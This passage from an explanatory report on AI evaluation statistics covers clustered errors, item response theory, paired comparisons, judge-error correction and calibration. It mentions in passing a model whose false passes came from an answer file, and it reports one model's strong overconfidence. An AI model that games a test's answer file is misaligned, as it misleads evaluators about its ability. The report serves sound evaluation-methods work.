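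Ordinary confidence intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide from end to end, even as the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The firm would understate its uncertainty in the same way if it wrote five rewordings of each of its 100 bugs and calculated the margin of error as if it had 500 independent items.

Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu also tried the equivalent method of resampling whole groups from the test's own results. On GSM-Symbolic, its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, they contained it 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects and 0% when they came from one, because there is no way to measure how much projects differ using only one.

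Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For mean accuracy, this brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to between 93% and 98% in the heavily grouped designs, but for pass@16 the share was as low as 76%. Grouping isn't always a serious problem. In SWE-bench, tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

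### Modelling the difficulty of each item

When many models have attempted the same items, a regression can use all their results to estimate how hard each item is. Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models for this. A basic model of this kind gives model j an ability θⱼ and item i a difficulty bᵢ, and relates them to the chance of success pᵢⱼ:

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ − bᵢ, where bᵢ ~ Normal(0, s²)

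The left side is the log-odds, which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. The regression treats the abilities as fixed unknowns and the difficulties as random effects, meaning draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. It is called "mixed" because it has both.

A model's generalized accuracy is its average chance of success over the bell curve of item difficulties. This can differ a lot from its chance of success on an item of average difficulty. A model with ability 2 passes an average item 88% of the time. If the standard deviation of the difficulties, s, is also 2, its generalized accuracy is only about 77%, because its chance of success falls more on hard items than it can rise on easy ones, where it is already near 100%.

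Keller and colleagues ran 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. They compared the mixed model with two simpler methods: the plain average, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, and a "regression-free" method that uses repeated trials. The three methods gave similar scores on GPQA Diamond but different margins of error. For benchmark accuracy, the plain average gave margins that were much too wide, because it includes random variation in which items were chosen, which doesn't affect accuracy on a fixed benchmark. For generalized accuracy, the plain average gave valid margins, but they were the widest of the three. The regression-free method gave narrower margins, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

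The mixed model also produced the variance split for the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks and the difficulty estimates for GPQA Diamond, where chemistry questions were particularly hard. An unusual difficulty estimate can also help an evaluator find a faulty question or a wrong answer key.

The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The basic model assumes that:

- Difficulties follow a bell curve. A benchmark that mixes trivial items with impossible ones breaks this assumption.
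- One number describes each model's ability, so the stronger model has the better chance on every item. This fails if one model is better at chemistry and another at physics.
- Results are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Several questions about one passage break this assumption unless the regression has a term for the passage.

Keller and colleagues claim these advantages only for a "well specified" mixed model, and they note that evaluators can check some of its assumptions against the data. A cautious evaluator could also report the regression-free interval, because a large disagreement between the two intervals probably means that something in the model is wrong. *HiBayES* (2025) introduced a software package for fitting similar regressions with Bayesian methods.

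### Item response theory and its critics

The basic mixed model is a close relative of item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. A common version adds a discrimination aᵢ, which describes how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

A pass on an item with a discrimination of 2 then counts as much towards a model's ability estimate as four passes on items with a discrimination of 0.5. As Jo and Wilson point out, two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. An evaluator who reports these estimates has to justify giving some items more weight.

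In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover the score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. They needed three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) to explain most of the variation between models, so a single estimate of safety ability would have been misleading.

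An exam might have thousands of students and 50 questions, while an AI benchmark might have 50 models and thousands of questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how this difference affects item response theory in a July preprint, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took question difficulties and model abilities from six common benchmarks, simulated results under three versions of the theory, and tried four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones gave unreliable difficulties and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

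Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that querying the same model repeatedly may reduce the noise in its results but doesn't add test-takers. Models that share an ancestor or training data aren't independent test-takers either. Takayama and Shimizu also combined MMLU results from two leaderboards and found that abilities shifted systematically between them. The theory assumes that an item works the same way for everyone who takes it, but the two leaderboards had tested models under different conditions.

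With enough models, the noise almost disappears. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted the theory to 1,000 open-weight models and 14,042 questions. Difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. But both halves came from the same families, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, so both would share any quirks in which questions those families get wrong. There are also far fewer than 1,000 frontier models to fit.

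Jiang and colleagues' criticism applies most directly to estimates of question difficulty and to rankings. It doesn't show that the intervals in AI 800-3 are wrong, because Keller and colleagues mainly used their model to estimate average accuracy, which requires less data than estimating a separate discrimination for every item. But 22 models is a small set, so Keller and colleagues' estimates of the difficulty of individual questions deserve more caution than the margins of error they give for the scores.

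### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, a paired comparison uses more of the available information than the common practice of checking whether the models' confidence intervals overlap. It subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each item and analyzes the differences. Hard items tend to lower both scores and easy items tend to raise both, so the subtraction cancels out this shared difficulty.

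For models X and Y with m trials each, the variance of the difference in scores is

(ω² + σ²ₓ/m + σ²ᵧ/m)/n

Here σ²ₓ and σ²ᵧ are the within-item variances of X and Y, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the models' chances of success. This variance is small when the same items are hard for both models. An evaluator comparing benchmark accuracies leaves ω² out.

Suppose X and Y both have the variances from the 200-item example, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.8. Then ω² = 0.14 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.056, and the margins for the difference in generalized accuracy, in percentage points, are:

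| Trials per item | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 3.5 |

With five trials, a 5-point gap is statistically significant in the paired comparison but not in the unpaired one. The two models' own intervals, each ±5.4 points, would overlap heavily.

Extra trials also reduce uncertainty more in a paired comparison than in a single score. Going from one trial to five cuts the paired margin by a third, but the margin for one model's score by only about a seventh. Pairing removes much of the luck in the items but none of the luck in the trials, so the trials account for more of the remaining uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared all pairs of models in several evaluations and found that luck in the trials usually adds more uncertainty to a paired difference than luck in the items does. Evaluators can therefore stop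 at a few trials when they measure one model, but may want more when they compare two similar ones.

Miller gives an invented example that combines pairing with clustering. One model leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. The other leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Only the lead on MATH is statistically significant, even though the second model wins on two of the three tests and by larger margins. HumanEval has too few problems for a 3.1-point lead to be significant, and MGSM's 2,500 questions form only 250 groups. Without the correction for groups, the lead on MGSM would have looked significant too.

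### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a difference δ between two models, a paired comparison then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²ₓ/m + σ²ᵧ/m)/δ²

items. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the power. With the variances above, a test that reliably detects a 3-point gap needs about 1,700 items with one trial each or about 730 with five. Miller's own example comes out at 969 items for a 3-point gap even with no luck in the trials, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

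The formula can also give the smallest gap that a test of a given size can reliably detect. If the same variances hold for the firm's 100 programs, that gap is about 12 points with one trial per program and about 8 with five. The firm could have calculated this before spending anything and known that its test could not settle whether a model scoring 74% is better than one scoring 70%. On a test with 41 items and one trial each, the smallest detectable gap is about 19 points.

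Expert-written benchmarks will rarely reach 1,000 items, so Miller's figure is more useful as a warning about small gaps between models' scores than as a rule for building tests. A small test can still be useful if the models are far apart or if the goal is to check whether any model can solve the problems.

When a study compares benchmarks rather than models, its power also depends on the number of models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined whether scores on MMLU translate into scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa found no sign that the newer test spreads models out differently once the scores are on a log-odds scale. However, only six models in the sample had scores on both tests, which gave the comparison 80% power only for a difference of about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models. The result is therefore weak evidence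 that the two tests are equivalent.

### Many comparisons at once

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to each comparison separately. Among 22 models there are 231 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, we would still expect about 12 pairs to show a significant difference by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 231 pairs, this raises the margin-of-error multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.7, which nearly doubles the width of every interval. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real differences. An evaluator who can accept a few mistakes among many findings may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false.

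Making fewer comparisons also helps. If the firm wants to know only whether each of 21 models differs from the one it already uses, it makes 21 comparisons, and the Bonferroni multiplier falls to about 3.0. Dunnett's test is designed for this situation and is slightly more efficient because it accounts for the baseline that all the comparisons share.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) combines Dunnett's test with a mixed-effects regression. Several models answered the same yes/no questions about 200 papers, and the regression included a random effect for each paper. Dunnett's test, comparing each model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave no strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or two other models differed from it. That result alone doesn't show that the cheaper models are as good. To show that, the evaluator needs confidence intervals for the differences that exclude any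 gap large enough to matter.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the evaluator made, including unpublished ones. If an evaluator compares two models on 20 benchmarks and publishes only the one significant gap, readers can't correct for the other 19 comparisons.

### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for rare events, such as a model leaking a password, and find none. The score is then 0% and the usual margin of error is also zero, so it is more useful to estimate how high the true failure rate could be.

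If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact number of clean trials needed as 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so each tenfold improvement takes about ten times as many trials. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day.

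The upper bound depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the evaluator's 300 clean trials are ten trials on each of 30 prompts, and that the model always fails on 2% of all possible prompts and never fails on the rest. The true failure rate is then 2%, twice the calculated upper bound. The chance that 30 random prompts include none of the bad ones is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the evaluator would more likely than not see no failures and report a bound that is too low. With 300 different prompts, the chance of missing all the bad ones would be about 0.2%.

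If each prompt either always fails or never fails, the evaluator has 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%. If the trials are fully independent, the bound is 1%. When no trials fail, ρ can't be estimated, so the results can't show which bound is closer to the truth. The evaluator has to use knowledge of how the test was built to decide what counts as an independent unit, and should do so before seeing the results.

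The choice of what to count as an independent result can change the conclusion. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an evaluation procedure for false alarms and found none in 20 separate components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once for every set of conditions gives 54 results, also with no false alarms, and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper cautiously bases its safety claim on the 20 components and uses the 54 results only as description. The firm's 30 prompts might need the same treatment. If someone wrote them by varying six templates, the evaluator may have only six independent results, and the exact upper bound rises to 39%.

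## Uncertainty that a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes how much a score might change if the evaluator ran the same kind of test again. It assumes the grader is right, the items suit the claim, and a pass shows the ability being tested. For example, Model B's false passes from the answer file would still count toward its score no matter how many programs the firm tested.

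Physicists call this kind of error systematic. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) contrast it with statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as more data are collected. Systematic uncertainty persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the assumption behind it. Resampling the test's own results can't reveal it, because every resample has the same error.

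### Repeated readings and other knowledge

Measurement science has a standard way of handling both kinds of uncertainty. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a Type A evaluation estimates uncertainty statistically from repeated measurements, while a Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specifications or expert judgement. For example, if a gauge reads to the nearest 0.01 mm, rounding can shift a reading by up to 0.005 mm either way. We can work this out from the gauge's resolution, but not from a hundred identical readings.

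If the sources of uncertainty are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

The standard errors of a test score are Type A. For a test with 200 items and five trials on each, the standard error for generalized accuracy was 2.8 points. Suppose the evaluator also believes, from checking some verdicts by hand, that the grader could have shifted the score by up to 3 points in either direction, with every value equally likely. The standard uncertainty of such a range is its half-width divided by √3, or 1.7 points, so the combined standard uncertainty is 3.3 points. With ten times as many items, the Type A part would fall to 0.9, but the grader part would stay at 1.7, so the combined figure would fall only to 1.9.

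The formula needs some care because grader errors may not be independent of the choice of items. Hard items can confuse both the model and the grader. Some errors also push the score in only one direction, such as leaked answers, which can raise a score but hardly ever lower it. For these, the evaluator should shift the estimate as well as widen the range. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) points out that the international guides behind this method cover quantities, not classifications. Evaluators can still use the method for scores, because a success rate is a quantity even though each pass or fail is a classification.

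### Correcting for the grader's errors

With a sample of human verdicts, an evaluator can measure a grader's mistakes instead of guessing their size. Suppose a judge model reads 1,000 answers from a chatbot and flags 10% of them as harmful. The judge's sensitivity is another name for its recall, here the share of harmful answers that it flags, and has nothing to do with a score's sensitivity to test conditions. Its specificity is the chance that it leaves a harmless answer alone. The flags come from both groups:

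observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers as harmful. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.92, the true rate is (0.10 − 0.08)/(0.90 − 0.08), or about 2.4%. About 24 of the answers are harmful, and the judge catches 22 of them. It also flags 78 of the 976 harmless ones, so its 10% flag rate is about four times the true rate.

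Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The judge above overstates true rates below 44% and understates those above it. If it marked exam answers with the same error rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would score 82%.

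The correction has its own uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled m₁ answers harmful and m₀ harmless. With 100 labels of each kind, the margin is about 6.7 points, so the true rate could be between zero and 9%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 8% to 12% and exclude the best estimate.

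Most of that margin comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about how often the judge flags harmless answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and then spending the remaining labels where they reduce the margin most. Here their rule would put about 178 of the 200 labels on harmless answers and cut the margin to about 5.3 points.

But the evaluator could ignore the judge, have people label 200 randomly chosen answers and report the share that are harmful. The margin of error would then be only about 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly when the judge is accurate and the true rate is not close to 0% or 100%. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier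 benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Formulas like this are awkward to use when the judge's verdict is only one step in a longer calculation. An evaluator can instead use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw many plausible sets of judge errors at random, recalculate the final figure for each, and see how widely the results vary. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a judge at the first stage of a three-stage test and found that the judge's errors changed the final rate by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Errors at the other two stages would add to this uncertainty.

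### A few human labels and many from a model

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels and a judge's labels together. The judge marks a large set of answers, people mark a small random sample that the judge has marked too, and the evaluator corrects the judge's rate by the average difference between the two:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

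Suppose the judge passes 68% of 5,000 essays. On a further 200, people pass 138 and the judge passes 134, and they disagree on ten essays. The people's pass rate on those 200 is 2 points higher than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 70%, with a margin of about 3.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 69% with a margin of 6.4 points, and people would have to mark about 730 essays to reduce that margin to 3.3. The combined estimate has a smaller margin because the judge and the people rarely disagree. The 200 essays are needed only to estimate the judge's average error, and that error varies much less from essay to essay than quality does.

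A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. For the rare harmful answers, PPI++ would narrow the human-only margin slightly, from 2.1 points to about 2.0.

The human sample has to resemble the large set. If the firm asked people to mark only the essays on which the judge seemed hesitant, the average difference would not apply to the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method assume that evaluators choose what to compare without looking at earlier results. Lee and colleagues say that the method gives wrong results if correct answers are more common in the human sample than in the large set. The Rogan–Gladen correction still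 works in that case, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

### When the judge treats two models differently

The error rates often don't stay the same. The developers of *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, keep a register of ways their test could go wrong, and one entry is a grader that makes more errors on some systems than on others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much damage this can do. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The answer key put Gemma 4.8 points ahead. Fiedler then estimated the lead from the verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large:

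| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every other error. Using the same error rates for both models made an already wrong estimate worse, with an interval that looked precise. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead threefold, and even its interval excluded the true value.

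Fiedler chose biology as a failure case. The judge did better in mathematics, where the two models were nearly equal. PPI++ gave an interval there that contained the true value, although the raw verdicts still showed a significant lead for Qwen. Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model's answers, publishing the denominator with its own interval, and weakening the claim if the denominator is small. Choosing the method that gives the most favourable result would defeat the purpose.

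Strong judges can also disagree with people often. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot answers with human preferences and found agreement on 68.34% of comparisons. People also disagree with one another about which answer they prefer, so the remaining 32% are not all the judge's mistakes. This makes it unclear what the true rate in the formula stands for, and collecting more labels would not resolve that.

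### Doubts that no resampling can measure

Other sources of uncertainty cannot be detected from the results. The items may not represent the tasks the firm cares about, some answers may have leaked into the training data undetected, or the test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Haußmann and colleagues note that the gap between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions of use is typically unobservable, and that most methods for estimating uncertainty are reliable only when the two match. An evaluator can still say how much such a problem could matter.

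Unrepresentative items are the easiest of these to deal with if the evaluator knows how they differ. Suppose 20% of the firm's test programs use a database, against 40% of its customers' programs, and model A repairs 50% of the database programs and 75% of the others. Its test score is 70%, but weighting the two groups by their share of customers' programs gives 65%. If 10% of real bugs are of a kind that the test doesn't contain, reweighting can't correct for them, because A's score on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. With a 65% score on the other 90% of bugs, A's overall rate lies between 58.5% and 68.5%, before any allowance for sampling error.

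We can bound the effect of undetected contamination in a similar way. If up to ten of the 100 items might have leaked, and A passed them only because of the leak, its real rate on the full test is between 60% and 70%. Adding the sampling margin widens the range to about 50% to 79%. Running more trials does not narrow the ten-point range that comes from possible leaks.

The firm could write 50 new programs and compare the scores, but the difference between a score on 100 old items and one on 50 new items is uncertain by about 16 points. Even identical scores would not rule out a sizeable leak. A report should therefore give the largest score inflation that the check could have missed, not merely state that the evaluator found no contamination.

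When particular test items are in doubt, a report should give the raw and corrected scores side by side, as with any other correction. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, and the raw count was 13 solved. An audit then showed that eight of the conjectures had already been solved when the scored test began, two of them by the model itself while it was drawing up the list. Three others weren't clear true-or-false questions. The model had answered two more only because the questions as written left out a condition that the original problems required. The paper reports 9 solved out of 87 as its main result and gives the raw 13 out of 100 beside it, so readers who disagree with the audit can see how much it changed the score.

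Doubt about what the test measures can't be expressed in percentage points. The firm can't put a margin of error on the gap between repairing small programs with one bug each and "programming skill". It can make the narrower claim that A repairs about 70% of programs like these, and name the evidence that would support a broader claim, such as a month's trial on its own code. An evaluator who invents a Type B figure for this doubt and adds it to the other uncertainties makes the total look more scientific than it is. Figures based on data, bounds based on a stated assumption and doubts without a number belong on separate lines.

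### The model's own confidence

Many evaluations also ask the model how sure it is of each answer. A's stated confidence is part of its output, and the firm can score it like the rest. It is different from the uncertainty in the firm's interval, which describes what the firm knows about A's success rate. A could claim to be 99% sure of every repair without narrowing that interval.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps:

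ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both, but they reward different things. Suppose A passes 70 of 100 items and states its confidence in one of these ways:

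| A's stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every item | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every item | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the items it passes, 10% on those it fails | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model that always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the firm decide which repairs to check. The model in the last row is far more useful, but its ECE is worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes this objection to relying on calibration alone. It adds that calibration depends on the set of questions, so a model can be well calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly calibrated on one topic within it.

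They also tested whether confidence is consistent with the rules of probability. They measured a Qwen model's confidence on two-step questions by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. When they gave it the answer to the first step, which can only make the question easier, its confidence fell in 31% of cases.

Evaluators therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 means the confidence scores are no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

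A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had agents answer 300 questions by looking up articles, and asked them at every step how likely their final answer was to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frontier model they tested, answered 71.7% correctly, against 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open model from 2024. But Gemini's calibration error over all steps was 0.248, about double Qwen's 0.125.

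Gemini was overconfident at every step. Qwen's lower figure understates its errors, because Qwen was 17 points too pessimistic at the first step and 32 points too optimistic at the sixth, which few runs reached. The comparison covers one task and two models, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B was a real example of a calibrated but useless model. On simulated household tasks, it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. Adjusting its confidence to match past results cut its calibration error to below 0.001, but only because the adjusted forecast was almost always about 11%. Its AUROC after the adjustment was 0.498.

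ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts on the 87 conjectures erred in the opposite direction. It forecast a 61.7% chance of success on average but solved 10.3% of the conjectures. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts helped identify the more promising problems. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

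Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list only problems it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, so the study can't show how the model rates problems it considers hopeless. Some of the nine solutions also share a method, which makes them weaker evidence than nine independent successes. Neither limitation comes close to explaining the 51-point gap.

### How much data a calibration claim needs

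Gaps this large are easy to see. Showing that a model is well calibrated takes much more data, as Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, demonstrates. To estimate accuracy, an evaluator averages over all the items. Calibration requires an estimate at every level of confidence, so the evaluator has to divide the items into bins. Too few bins blur different levels together, and too many leave only a handful of items in each. With B bins, m labelled items and an error rate ε, the error in the calibration estimate is at most roughly

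L/B + √(εB/m)

L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change. If L is 1, a ten-point rise in confidence can change the gap by no more than ten points. The best choice of B makes the two terms equal, and each is then

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang proves that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, no method can do better on randomly drawn items in the worst case. To estimate ECE to within δ, the evaluator needs about

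m = Lε/δ³

labelled items. Halving δ takes eight times as many items, whereas halving a margin for accuracy takes four times as many. For a model with a 5% error rate and L = 1, a precision of 0.02 takes about 6,250 items and a precision of 0.01 takes 50,000.

On MMLU's 14,042 questions, Wang puts the floor for calibration at about 0.028 and the floor for accuracy at 0.006. (The inputs given for the calibration figure produce 0.025.) As models improve, the calibration floor shrinks more slowly than the error rate, which is what the title refers to. If the error rate falls eightfold, the calibration floor only halves, so it becomes four times as large relative to the error rate.

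The result assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and estimates of L are very uncertain. The proof that no method can do better also assumes that the model's confidence values cluster around its overall accuracy. That proof describes the worst case, so a particular model may be easier to check. The theorem does not specify the constants, so the formula gives an order of magnitude rather than an exact threshold.

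Some of Wang's conclusions go further than the theorem allows, including the claim that 65% of MMLU's subjects can't be used to rank three models at all. Wang reaches that figure by comparing gaps in accuracy with the floor for calibration. In professional law, for example, the models differ by up to 4 points on 1,534 questions, and Wang compares this with a floor of 17.5 points. Wang's own formula for accuracy gives a floor of about 2.3 points, so the 4-point gap is probably real.

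Wang identifies a more useful exception, in which evaluators can choose which confidence levels to test. The error then falls to about √(ε/m), much as it does for accuracy. With 2,000 labels on MMLU, this approach's estimates were within 0.01 of the true calibration error for all three models. An evaluator could do the same by running the model on many unlabelled items and paying people to label only those at the confidence levels that need more data. Some labels are still necessary, because without any, a well-calibrated model can look identical to a badly calibrated one.

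Wang's formula gives a floor of about 0.1 for Lin and colleagues' 300 questions with L = 1, so the difference of 0.123 between Gemini and Qwen is barely above it. Gemini's overconfidence is much more certain. Average confidence minus the success rate needs no bins, so estimating it takes about as much data as estimating accuracy. For Gemini's early steps, the gap was 24.5 points, with an interval from 19 to 30. A small test is often enough to show that a model is overconfident, but rarely enough to show that it is well calibrated.

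## Choosing the order of the stages, with a worked example

The case for assessing accuracy, attribution, sensitivity and uncertainty in that order rests on three claims. First, the questions need different data. A score needs only passes and failures, attribution needs logs and reruns, sensitivity needs runs under new conditions, and uncertainty needs more trials or more items. Second, later answers depend on earlier ones, because a precise margin of error is of little use if many of the passes behind the score are false. Third, later stages take more resources, so the checks that need the least should come first.

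The closest precedent comes from air pollution. Dennis, Fox and colleagues (2008), in *On the Evaluation of Regional-Scale Photochemical Air Quality Modeling Systems*, proposed a four-part scheme after a workshop of nearly 100 experts. The US Environmental Protection Agency applies it to CMAQ, its computer model of pollutants such as ozone. In EPA's *CMAQ Model Evaluation Framework*, the parts amount to these questions:

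- Operational evaluation: does the model give the right answers?
- Diagnostic evaluation: does it give them for the right reasons?
- Dynamic evaluation: does it capture changes in air quality that really happened?
- Uncertainty analysis: how much confidence do its predictions deserve?

The match with the four questions about AI models is close, but dynamic evaluation is stricter than most sensitivity tests because it checks the model against historical records of what happened when emissions or the weather changed.

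Dennis and colleagues put the comparison with measured pollution first but don't treat that order as a rule for everyone. A forecaster mainly needs tomorrow's prediction to be right, but a regulator who wants to know what an emissions cut would do also needs the model's chemistry to be right. For the regulator, matching past measurements is necessary but not enough. EPA adds that the four types of evaluation overlap and studies often combine them.

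In *In Search of a New Paradigm for Evaluating Models*, Solazzo, Hogrefe and Galmarini (2017) reviewed three rounds of an international air quality model comparison that began in 2010. On average, the models' ozone errors had not shrunk. Modellers learned much more from splitting the errors by type and time scale than from a single score, but they still couldn't trace the errors to specific processes. Evaluators who wait for a complete diagnosis before doing anything else may therefore wait a long time.

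### How well the argument holds

Some of the questions can be answered with the same data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four harnesses on 15 tasks per combination. The results give each model's score and show how the scores depend on the harness. The choice of harness accounted for 2.9% of the variation in results and the choice of model for 0.8%. Because there were so few tasks and only one trial on each, the paper treats these figures only as a sign of which factor matters more.

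A regression can do the same thing more formally. One fit with terms for the model, the token budget, their interaction and the difficulty of each task gives the comparison between models, its sensitivity to the budget and the margins of error. It can't attribute errors, because it counts a false pass as a pass. So someone still has to read the logs before trusting the fit, even if all the data came in at once.

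Later answers depend on earlier ones, but earlier answers can also depend on later ones. Attribution can uncover a fault that forces the evaluator to redo the headline score, as it did when METR revised its tasks and had to re-estimate 14 models. Raising the token budget is a sensitivity test, and it is also the best way to find out whether a lack of tokens caused the failures. Uncertainty matters from the start, since an evaluator who doesn't know the margin of error can't tell whether a gap between two models is worth investigating. Dennis and colleagues similarly note that the performance of pollution models is hard to judge without knowing the uncertainty in both the predictions and the measurements.

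Cost doesn't rise steadily from one stage to the next either. Computing an interval costs almost nothing once the results exist, which is another reason not to leave it until last. Collecting enough new items to narrow that interval may cost more than everything before it. Paying people to read logs can easily cost more than the runs that produced them.

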